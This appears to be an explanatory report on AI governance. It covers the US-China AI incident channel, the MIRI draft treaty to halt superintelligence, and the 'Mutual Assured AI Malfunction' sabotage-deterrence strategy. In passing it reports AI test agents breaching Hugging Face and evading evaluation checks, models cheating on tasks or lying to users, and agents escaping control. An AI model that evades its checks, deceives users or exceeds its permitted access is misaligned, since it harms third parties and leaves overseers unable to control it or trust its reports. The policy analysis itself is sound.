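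It isn't clear when the dialogue began. Both governments wrote of a "next" exchange, which implies that the September talks in New York were the first, and *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also treated them as the first. But Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that the first talks would come in November.

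A more serious disagreement concerns the purpose of the dialogue. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he expected to discuss the technology at length but did not want to change anything, and claimed that China took the same position. Xi said at the White House that both countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the summit, Kratsios wrote that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

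China wants the dialogue to move in that direction. Guo called it an important pathway for global AI governance, in which he wanted the UN to have a central role. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that the two countries should jointly discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). The United States has therefore accepted the dialogue on the understanding that it will not produce global rules, while China hopes that it will. The talks can probably continue despite this disagreement as long as they are about accidents and criminals. Bessent suggested topics of that kind, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

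The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). This could matter for AI too, because an AI system that broke into a military network might look like a deliberate attack, and the officers who first noticed it would probably use a military crisis line.

### What would count as an incident?

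Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what notice each side would give the other, and neither government has said. At the New York talks, the United States had proposed alerts for AI incidents that amount to national security threats, according to Stan. That threshold leaves each government to decide which incidents count as threats.

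Outside experts have suggested tighter definitions. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* recommends limiting the channel to risks both countries share, namely misuse by non-state groups, malfunctions, loss of control, theft by third parties and unintended effects across borders. Hostile acts that one government attributes to the other would go through other channels. The table applies both approaches to invented cases.

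| Event | As a "national security threat" | As a "shared risk" |
|---|---|---|
| A developer loses control of an AI agent during a test, and it breaks into companies abroad | Depends on which companies | Yes |
| Criminals use a freely available model to shut down a hospital network | Only if the attack is large | Yes |
| One government's spies steal a model from the other country | Yes | No |
| A developer finds before release that its model can help design a pathogen | Possibly | Unclear, because nothing has happened yet |

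The last case may be the most important, because a warning before release could prevent harm, while a later one mostly helps in dealing with the damage. But a government that gives an early warning would also reveal to a rival what a model can do and that its safeguards may be weak. It therefore has good reason to stay silent, especially while it is competing for a lead.

Besides defining when to call, the two sides would have to agree how quickly a warning must follow discovery, what it must contain, whether the other side must reply and what it may do with the information. An American official can pass on only what American companies have reported, so the channel depends on each country's rules for its own developers. Reporting an incident might also expose a company to blame or lawsuits, unless the two governments agreed to keep notices confidential.

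Governments have a more complete duty to report nuclear accidents. After the Chernobyl accident in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for about two days, until Swedish instruments had picked up the radiation. By September, governments had adopted a convention that requires a state to promptly notify others of an accident whose radiation could significantly affect them, and to give its time, location and nature. An AI incident would be harder to notice from abroad, because a copied model or a hidden intrusion gives off nothing like radiation that other countries could measure.

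The Tribune argues that the hotline between Washington and Moscow worked because both sides knew what a nuclear incident looked like, and that an AI hotline lacks any such shared understanding. This is broadly right, but the nuclear precedent was less tidy than that. The 1963 hotline agreement set up the equipment without listing the occasions for using it, and only in 1971 did the United States and the Soviet Union agree to notify each other of events such as an unauthorised incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. It is not surprising, then, that an AI channel announced in September 2026 still had no definition of an incident by November, though a gap of eight years would be much more worrying.

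Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, look to a closer precedent, the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers meet to discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such mechanisms last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in attending. Logogram likewise recommends routine exchanges between emergencies, which make a line of communication more likely to work in a crisis.

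But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 in protest at the visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Withholding communication is one way Beijing shows displeasure. The voluntary AI channel that Logogram proposes would be easy to agree on, but it would also be easy to suspend.

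### Before Shenzhen, still no working channel

On 10 November Bessent explained in more detail what the United States wanted from its dialogue with China. He expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue should also prevent misunderstandings between two systems whose interests would not always coincide.

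Sharing test methods would go further than a hotline. If both countries tested for the same dangerous capabilities in the same way, they could at least discuss comparable results. Sharing them is also risky, because a detailed test of whether a model can help make a weapon reveals something about how to make one. The two governments could start with general methods and keep the most sensitive questions secret.

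VOA (2026), citing Reuters, reported that the incident channel was still not operational in mid-November. People briefed on the preparations said that communication had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent can presumably reach He if something goes wrong, but he would have to learn of it first, and others in Washington would probably hear about an escaped AI agent before he did.

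### Shenzhen: an understanding that nobody wrote down

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and called this one of the main achievements of the trip. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he described the agreement in several ways, saying that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, and that no major operation should be launched without human involvement.

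The first version, which covers any military decision, would change how armed forces already operate. Some warships carry close-range guns that can detect and fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would be too slow. The rule would forbid this unless "involved" were read generously. The version about launching major operations would allow those guns, but it would forbid very little, since no government has shown any wish to let software start a war.

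The understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA. In China's account, Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI always under human control, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported. That is compatible with Bessent's claim, but Xi had said much the same in Washington about human control, without mentioning weapons.

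There are reasons to think the two governments agreed on something. The understanding would extend what Xi accepted in Lima, and it suits both sides, since neither wants the other's software to start a war by accident. But the White House had already reported Xi's agreement to the term "super intelligence" in stronger words than Beijing used. The evidence supports at most an oral understanding on the general principle, and the two governments may understand the details differently.

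Those details would decide whether the agreement has any effect. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how it would monitor the agreement, and that they still have to settle which operations count as major and how much human participation is enough. Without a definition, a commander who approves forty targets in ten minutes could count as involved, just like one who spends an hour checking a machine's advice. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He said that China's armed forces wanted AI precisely so that they could act faster than an adversary. If so, each human check puts them at a military disadvantage by slowing them down, and a promise without a definition gives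 commanders little reason to accept that.

Liao also said that experts still lack concrete scenarios for how an AI error could start, widen or prolong a war. Working through such scenarios together would suit the new dialogue, because it would reveal fewer secrets than sharing model tests and could show officials where a human check is worth the delay.

In their public remarks, the two presidents were no closer than before on wider rules. At the summit Trump called the technology "almost completely good", said people had to watch some bad elements, and opposed any "globalist regulation". Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The two sides did agree to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling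 for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The AI commitments might eventually be written into that plan, but there is no published indication so far that it will cover AI.

### The United Nations and the Call for Control

Most countries have no seat in these talks, and the UN is the main place where they can discuss AI. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two non-binding resolutions on AI by consensus, one led by the United States and one by China. In August 2025 it created two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others, with meetings scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

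The Assembly limited both bodies to non-military AI, and neither can inspect a developer or order a state to do anything. The panel would help negotiators if governments that disagree about policy accepted its account of the facts, but its experts can assess only what developers and governments let them see.

Some leaders want the UN to go much further. In September 2026, days before the Washington summit, 22 political leaders from 20 countries and the European Union launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" alongside the UN General Assembly. According to the Tribune, the signatories included the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The leaders cited cases in which AI had got around the checks meant to test it, including one in July 2026 when AI agents that OpenAI was testing breached the model-sharing site Hugging Face.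 The UN's scientific panel said that breach had exposed the "unravelling" of existing safeguards.

The signatories want companies to publish safety protocols, backed by mandatory testing and outside review. They want governments to develop common standards and report serious incidents to one another. They also ask the UN to consider a body similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency that could set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

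The Call is only a political declaration, but the signatories could carry out some of it. They can require testing of models sold in their own markets, and the European Union's market is large enough to matter to developers. They could also start reporting incidents to one another without waiting for other countries, although the reports would mostly concern harm from models built elsewhere. The verification body would be harder to put into practice, because the most important sites to inspect are in the United States and China, and neither country signed.

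India, Japan, South Korea and Britain also didn't sign the Call. Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates did, although they belong to Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, so close partners' reluctance to annoy the United States doesn't explain the split very well. The Tribune suggests that India preferred to keep its options open. India has long argued that AI rules must not perpetuate the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and the Call acknowledges this concern.

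The Tribune sees the US-China channel as a private forum where two countries could eventually set the rules for everyone else. Logogram prefers a channel with only two members, because the United States and China lead in frontier AI and a smaller group brings fewer competing agendas. The case for two members is stronger for passing on urgent warnings than for deciding what counts as an incident. Two officials can hold a call within minutes, and a wider group might leak the details before anyone had fixed the fault. But a runaway agent or a released model could do as much harm in Nairobi as in Washington, and the channel does not require either country to tell Kenya.

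### Miami in December

As of early December, the G20 leaders were due to meet near Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to TASR's *Trump nevie, či bude Putin na nadchádzajúcom summite G20 v Miami* (2026). The meeting is unlikely to produce new international rules. The United States holds the presidency, has cut the agenda to four tracks and presents AI mainly as an innovation issue, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* (2026). It has also asked the other members not to use the G20 to govern AI, Stan reported.

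A fourth meeting between Trump and Xi is more promising. The two presidents confirmed in September that they would meet at the G20, according to CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*. By early December, neither government appeared to have reported a separate November session of the AI dialogue. They may think the exchanges around Shenzhen met the deadline, which would fit both the American and Chinese wording. But a few minutes on AI in a meeting that also covers tariffs and Taiwan cannot settle what counts as an incident. That requires officials with the time and authority to draft a definition.

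## What would a treaty halting superintelligence contain?

No government appears to have proposed a treaty to halt superintelligence, so the most detailed text comes from researchers at MIRI who want one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty in fifteen articles, with notes on arms control precedents. The agreement would stop the training of more capable general-purpose models, possibly for decades, but people could keep using existing models.

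### The aim, and who would be in charge

Article I bars parties from developing or deploying superintelligence, and from permitting activities that "materially advance" towards it. Article II defines superintelligence as any AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors cannot measure that ability in advance, so the working rules apply to training compute, chips and research topics, which they can check.

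Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China, though it could admit others. It would appoint the head of the second body, the Coalition Technical Body, which would update the definitions and thresholds. Both council members would have to agree to any new measure, and either could veto a decision by the technical body. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Other countries could join the agreement, and the council could invite some of them to its debates.

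The double veto protects China and the United States from each other, but either could also use it to block an inspection on its own territory, because inspecting a suspicious site requires consensus on the council. The drafters took the idea of such inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to rely heavily on their own intelligence services in any case, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned.

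### Limits on training and on chips

Article IV sets the compute thresholds. The examples in the table use the usual rule of thumb, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Training run | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, no approval | 1 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens: 3 × 10²¹ |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance, then written approval | 7 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens: 8.4 × 10²² |
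| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban | 100 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens: 9 × 10²⁴ |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban | 70 billion parameters, 500 billion new tokens: 2.1 × 10²³ |

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill and the EU's AI Act, which imposes extra duties above the threshold rather than a ban. It is slightly below the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and was near the state of the art in August 2025. The drafters chose this limit because they did not expect models of that size to be dangerous with 2025 methods, and because it left some margin for better methods. They would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but they say nobody can confidently predict this before training.

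By the middle of 2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of them were free to download. The separate limit on further training is meant to stop anyone from improving them substantially.

The chip rules back up the training limits. Anyone with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a declared facility open to monitoring. Countries would have 120 days to find and gather these clusters. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work.

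The number 16 comes from a calculation of how long a small, unmonitored cluster would need to perform a given amount of computation. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s reach 10²² FLOP in about a week and 10²⁴, enough to break the main ban, in two years. Ten such sets could break the ban in about ten weeks if they worked together as efficiently as a single cluster. The draft forbids linking sets, and a revised version also limits the memory in an unmonitored set to make linking harder.

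### One company's training run

Suppose Canada has joined, and a Canadian company wants to train the second model in the table to help doctors write up their notes. The run would take 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, which puts it in the middle band. The company plans to use 256 H100s, far more than 16, so the chips are already in a declared facility.

Before the run starts, Canada must report it to the technical body. The report has to include all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the compute. Staff of the technical body may examine the data under supervision but may not copy it freely, which matters here because the data contain medical records. An American and a Chinese inspector then come to the facility and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both must give written approval, and either can refuse or insist on changes. (The drafters' notes at one point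 describe this band as needing a report but no approval. The article itself requires approval, and so does their summary of the plan.)

If the company starts without approval, Canada has broken the agreement, because each country answers for everyone in its jurisdiction. Any other party can raise a concern, which Canada must acknowledge within 36 hours and explain within five days. But 256 chips would finish this run in about four days, so the company could have its model before the explanation was due. To stop it in time, the monitors at the facility would have to notice the run and have someone cut the power.

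If Canada fails to deal with the company, the Executive Council can demand more monitoring, make Canada give up AI hardware, call for sanctions or recommend force. Force is an option even over a model that writes medical notes, because Article II presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the limits is aimed at creating superintelligence. Inspectors therefore do not have to prove what a developer intended, but a careless company is treated like a reckless one. Other clauses soften this by requiring force to be necessary, proportionate and a last resort.

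The company could also try to avoid the inspectors by buying 16 H100s, putting them in an office and training the same model there in about two months. This would break Article IV, but no one would be monitoring the chips. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because they think small models pose little risk. The agreement is much better at stopping training runs above the upper limit, which it bans outright.

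### The ban on research

A cap on compute becomes less effective as researchers find ways to get the same capabilities from less compute. Article VIII therefore restricts research that makes AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts work that would help people evade the checks, such as designing more efficient AI chips or finding ways to make chips outside the monitored supply chain.

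The drafters worry about sudden advances as well as the steady fall in compute needs. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold. Another advance of that size could make a banned capability possible on permitted hardware with little warning. An entirely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips, which would make the thresholds almost irrelevant.

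Each country would set up an agency to tell researchers which topics were off limits, punish violations and take charge of accidental discoveries. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers from any member country and place auditors in high-risk organisations. An earlier version would also have let officials monitor researchers' whereabouts, but the revised text would let them monitor only employment status. The revision also dropped a reference to the death penalty for treasonous disclosures under a 1946 American nuclear law, which the earlier version had cited as a possible template for severe penalties.

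How intrusive this would be depends on how many people the agencies have to watch. The leading AI companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier models. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have basic technical knowledge. A small agency could watch the companies' technical staff, but watching everyone with basic technical knowledge, any of whom could develop a new approach to AI, would require something close to mass surveillance.

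### States that stay outside

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped, the next country would probably need a couple of years. A halt therefore has to cover every country, which no arms treaty has managed. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea left it to build them too. The drafters think that even one country building superintelligence outside a treaty would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

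The first tool is trade, and access to hardware would be the main reward for joining. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips, or the machines that make them, to a country outside the agreement. They would also need authorisation to sell it other chips made on a 28-nanometre process or finer, which include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops. An outsider could still rent AI chips over the internet, as long as the chips stayed in a monitored facility.

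If trade restrictions fail, members can turn to sanctions, visa bans and the UN Security Council. Article XII then permits "Protective Actions", which include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. The article forbids using them as a pretext for annexation or regime change. A government that believes it has credible evidence may act alone against a member or non-member, without a prior vote of the council.

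The legal basis for such strikes is doubtful. The draft invokes the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, which applies when an armed attack occurs. Many states reject pre-emptive self-defence even against an army that is preparing to invade, and training a model is much further from an armed attack. A treaty also cannot take away the rights of a state that never signed it. Members could promise not to object to one another's strikes, but the country they bombed would still have a strong legal complaint.

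### Leaving the agreement and ending the halt

A country could withdraw on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause with 90 days' notice. Unusually, the draft would also require the departing country to hand over or disable all its larger AI clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips during those 12 months. After it left, members could still use force if it tried to build superintelligence.

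This would strongly deter a small country, but it would require the United States to dismantle much of its technology industry under Chinese supervision, which no president would plausibly do. A great power that wanted to leave would probably keep its chips and dare the others to respond. The drafters suggest stronger options, such as mutual kill switches that would let each power permanently shut off the other's chips, but left them out of the text.

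The terms for ending the halt are much vaguer. The agreement would have no expiry date, and its members would review it every three years. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift the restrictions after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems reliably pursue the aims people intend) and agreed that their methods would work for superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single development project under global monitoring, but they leave the details open to debate.

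Leaving this question open gives each council member a great deal of power, because raising a threshold or amending the text requires both of them. Either could keep the halt in place after the scientific conditions had been met. The country that was behind when the agreement began might have good reason to keep the halt if it also preserved its rival's lead, or it might press for an early end so that it could catch up. Negotiators would have to settle at least who judges the evidence before either side signed.

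### Why halt rather than regulate?

A softer system would license developers and let them proceed when their models passed safety tests. The drafters object that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align a very capable system, so there would be no reliable test to pass. They point out that developers have not solved much easier problems. Users can still talk models into giving forbidden answers, and some models cheat on tasks or lie to users despite their developers' efforts.

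They also think waiting until models become more dangerous would be too risky. Once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe, governments must control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a successor. This is a strong argument for acting early, because a ban on training doesn't have to restrict ordinary users the way a ban on running a model would.

Some AI companies hope to have AI systems do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. The drafters reply that early systems may be too weak to solve alignment, and that systems strong enough to solve it may already be untrustworthy. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. They want an agreement that can last for decades because nobody knows how long the research will take, and governments could end a long halt early.

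Their case for any halt rests on the size of the danger. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of respondents who had published at top AI conferences put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10 per cent or more. If the real chance is anywhere near 10 per cent, even a very costly halt is hard to call disproportionate.

But a large danger does not by itself show that a treaty would work. The drafters start from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by their MIRI colleagues Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks the book's reasoning into separate claims and finds that the book argues two of them far less fully than the rest, that a treaty is the best way to avert catastrophe and that states must enact it now. The draft agreement fills some of that gap. It explains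 well why the parts of a halt depend on one another, but it gives no estimate of how likely the halt as a whole is to fail. If a halt mainly drove the work into secret military laboratories, regulated progress in the open could be safer.

### What the drafters concede

Scher and colleagues say the political will for such an agreement does not exist. They think neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough in mid-2025, and they expect this to change only if leaders come to understand the danger. There has been little sign of that change in diplomacy since then, as the two governments have yet to define an AI incident, let alone a limit.

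The draft therefore comes with a possible path in stages. It starts with a joint declaration by the two presidents, including a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and similar targets. Secure channels between officials, confidential disclosures and advance notice of large training runs come next, followed by binding limits. The two governments' incident channel resembles the secure channels in the second stage, but they have not announced anything like the first stage's promise on cyberattacks.

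The drafters also admit that technical change could undermine the agreement. Based on what was known about AI methods in 2025, they thought the limits would probably be sufficient if governments adopted them soon. If the compute needed for a given capability has kept falling threefold a year, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit in late 2026 can do what took 3 × 10²⁴ a year earlier, which eliminates the margin between the limit and DeepSeek-V3. To get the same protection today, a government would then have to set the limit at about a third of the draft's figure.

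A limit on training also does not restrict the models that already exist, or the gains they make from computing for longer on each question. Companies could keep running systems like the OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face. The longer governments wait to sign, the more capable the models still in use will be, and the more a halt would need controls on running models, which its drafters hoped to avoid.

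Even with the right thresholds, the agreement would leave the chips intact. A country that decided to break the agreement could start training at once, whereas rebuilding a destroyed chip industry might take a decade. The drafters kept the chips because people value today's AI services and governments would be even less likely to agree to destroy the hardware.

### Four objections

Critics can object that a halt would slow economic growth and medical progress. If advanced AI would have added one percentage point a year to growth, a twenty-year halt would leave the world economy about 18 per cent smaller than it could have been. Some people would also die of diseases that AI might have helped to cure. The drafters reply that existing models would stay in service, that safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars could still improve, and that a halt would postpone most of the benefits,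 while extinction would end them. This reply is convincing if the chance of extinction is 10 per cent, but many people would reasonably reject a halt if the chance were one in ten thousand. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the size of the risk and only partly about the value of progress.

The research ban is harder to defend. A method that lets a model learn from fewer examples could help a hospital that has few scans of a rare disease, but also make a frontier model cheaper to train. Even safety research could be banned, since understanding how a model works may show how to improve it. Scher and colleagues dislike the ban but think a halt cannot last without it. They note that governments already restrict nuclear research, and suggest starting with restrictions on funding and publication, because most researchers want to keep their jobs and obey the law.

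Some of the cited precedents are discouraging. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes until 1996, but the methods spread around the world anyway. In 1979 it tried to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on whether such a ban violated free speech. Ideas about AI are more like encryption than plutonium because a researcher can write them down and test many of them on modest hardware. A ban would probably slow the field greatly by removing money and large teams, but it would be unlikely to stop it.

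An authoritarian government could use the same powers to track scientists or control computing. The drafters answer that the present course is worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of a superintelligence. That comparison assumes that somebody could control one, which the drafters doubt. They argue more convincingly that governments can write the powers narrowly and have several countries oversee them.

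Enforcing the treaty against countries outside it could lead to war. A government that does not believe in the danger would see a strike on its data centres as ordinary aggression, and might retaliate. The evidence could also be wrong, as it was when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. The drafters reply that force comes last and that openness about chips would reduce mistakes. This may be enough for a small country that depends on imported chips, but not for a nuclear power, because a strike could start a nuclear war. Against such a country the agreement would rely on persuasion and on mutual fear of sabotage, a form of deterrence that some strategists prefer to a treaty.

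Finally, a two-member council would govern laboratories in nearly two hundred countries. In the example above, a Canadian company needs a Chinese official's written consent to train a modest model in Canada, and Canada has no vote on the rule. The drafters reply that no agreement can work without the United States and China, that a small council can act quickly, and that it can grow. They compare it to the International Atomic Energy Agency's board, which oversees nuclear inspections but has 35 members.

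Their reply explains why the two powers must be on the council, but not why nobody else should be. Some others have a strong claim to a seat, because the agreement depends on Dutch machines, Korean memory and Taiwanese factories. Taiwan is the most awkward case, since China would not accept it as a state party. The drafters note that Taiwan already admits nuclear inspectors without belonging to the nuclear treaty, and a similar arrangement might work here. The other suppliers could ask for votes in return for their cooperation. A council that gave them some would probably act more slowly but be easier for everyone else to accept.

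### How this compares with other calls for a ban

Most campaigners ask for something much less specific. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, published a Statement on Superintelligence that calls for a prohibition on its development until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement does not specify a compute threshold, inspections or penalties. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent modern AI researchers, were among the first to sign.

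The MIRI draft has no condition about public support, and two governments would decide when to resume. It is also far stricter than the statement about what must stop. Someone could sign the statement and still want better general-purpose models next year, as long as developers stopped short of superintelligence. The draft would require developers to stop well before that, at a level that leading models had already passed in 2025.

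The Sanders–Casar bill falls between the two. It has a threshold but would bind only developers under American law. Its sponsors and the signatories of the statement can avoid much of the argument about research bans and military strikes because they have not said how they would stop a developer in a country that refuses to join. If they want a worldwide ban, they will eventually have to answer that question, and the MIRI draft suggests the answers may be unwelcome.

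## What are the alternatives to a halt?

A government that fears advanced AI but does not want to stop building it has other options. Rivals could threaten to sabotage a dangerous project, a coalition of democracies could use its lead to slow down, or an industry-funded body could test models before release. Governments could also create an agency with inspectors, or sign a broad treaty now and negotiate its limits later.

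### Deterrence by sabotage

Nuclear powers avoid attacking one another partly because each could destroy the other in return, which strategists call mutual assured destruction. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a similar standoff over AI, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit. Eric Schmidt is the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out.

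The argument starts with a state whose rival is close to building superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of the system, it may learn to find hidden nuclear submarines or shoot down incoming missiles, and could then dictate terms to everyone else. If the rival loses control, everyone is in danger. Either way, the state that is behind has a strong reason to stop the project.

A state that wants to stop a rival's AI project also has the means to do so. Its spies can find out what the rival is training, and insiders or hackers can then quietly corrupt the data or the model, so that months of work produce a disappointing system. If that fails, the state can openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant, or destroy the building with missiles. As a last resort, it can threaten targets unrelated to AI.

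The builder can do little to protect itself. Burying a large data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and the site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. A government that understands this should not bid for dominance, because it would expect to lose the project before finishing it.

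Hendrycks and colleagues think this standoff already exists and needs no treaty, as long as governments recognise it. To keep it stable, however, the United States and China would have to build their largest data centres far from cities and leave them unfortified, much as a 1972 treaty on missile defences left the United States and the Soviet Union open to attack. Each would also have to make clear which steps it was ready to take against a threatening project, so that the other did not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war.

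Deterrence works only on governments that have something to lose, so the plan adds nonproliferation for terrorists and rogue regimes. States would track advanced chips as they track enriched uranium, protect the files that contain the strongest models, and press companies to build in safeguards against misuse. The United States and China could do all of this even if the theory of sabotage turned out to be wrong, since neither wants terrorists to have an AI that can design a virus.

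Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it, and because a treaty without verification or the threat of force would not last. The MIRI draft includes both verification and the threat of force, so the second objection is much stronger against a simple pause than against that draft. Hendrycks and colleagues also reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which a commission advising Congress had proposed. They argue that China could watch the site by satellite, and that a large share of the top researchers the project would need are Chinese nationals.

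### Would a rival see the bid in time?

A rival could locate a large data centre, since it takes a long time to build and shows up on satellite images, but would find it much harder to learn what the chips were doing. The same chips can be used to answer customers' questions one week and train a new model the next, and the decisive improvement may be a few pages of code. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to find out through espionage, since a single undiscovered flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on a project at most companies. They are probably right about companies with ordinary office security, but a government developing AI in secret would take more care.

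Even a developer can be slow to learn what its own systems are doing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but the company realised only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report. A foreign intelligence service would have less access than OpenAI did, and would still have to convince its own leaders before anyone acted.

The rival also has to decide which project justifies sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems improve their successors so fast that one state may gain a permanent lead. But such a recursion has no obvious starting point. By September 2026 Amodei was writing that AI had begun to build better AI across the industry, and no government is publicly known to have sabotaged an American developer in response. China may not have thought that any project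 justified sabotage, may have lacked the means, or may have acted so quietly that nobody noticed. If outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right, the builders may not be able to either, and they have little reason to feel deterred.

Some simple arithmetic shows how reliable the threat would have to be. Suppose a successful bid is worth G to the state that makes it, and a bid that a rival stops in time costs L. If p is the chance that the rival stops it, the bid is a bad gamble only when

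p > G / (G + L).

Nuclear retaliation would cause enormous losses. If those losses were ten times what a first strike could gain, a 9 per cent chance of retaliation would be enough to deter the strike. The owner of a failed AI project loses only a data centre and some time. If dominance is worth ten times that, a rival must be able to stop the project more than 91 per cent of the time to deter it.

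A government that feared losing control of its own system would value success less, which would make it easier to deter. But Hendrycks and colleagues warn that officials who fear defeat might accept a double-digit chance of losing control. They contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who wanted the chance of the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere to be below three in a million.

### Would the response stay limited?

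A rival can strengthen its threat by making the consequences of a failed bid worse, which is why the possible responses extend to targets outside AI. A determined government may accept the risk if only its data centres are threatened, but threatening its cities or armies could turn a dispute over a training run into a war between nuclear powers.

Quiet sabotage has problems of its own, even though it looks like the safest option. Training runs often go wrong without sabotage, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it gives a saboteur cover. Because such failures are common, a government might also blame a rival for an ordinary bug and retaliate. An attack that nobody notices also does not warn the next builder. Hendrycks and colleagues want each side's readiness to attack to be common knowledge, which is hard to combine with attacks that leave few signs.

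Stuxnet, which proponents of sabotage cite as a precedent, was only a partial success. The computer worm, which came to light in 2010, destroyed about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant. Iran replaced them and continued to enrich uranium, while the worm spread to computers in many other countries. An AI developer with good backups might recover even sooner. Sabotage can therefore delay a project, but a rival might have to repeat it many times as the project's defenses improved.

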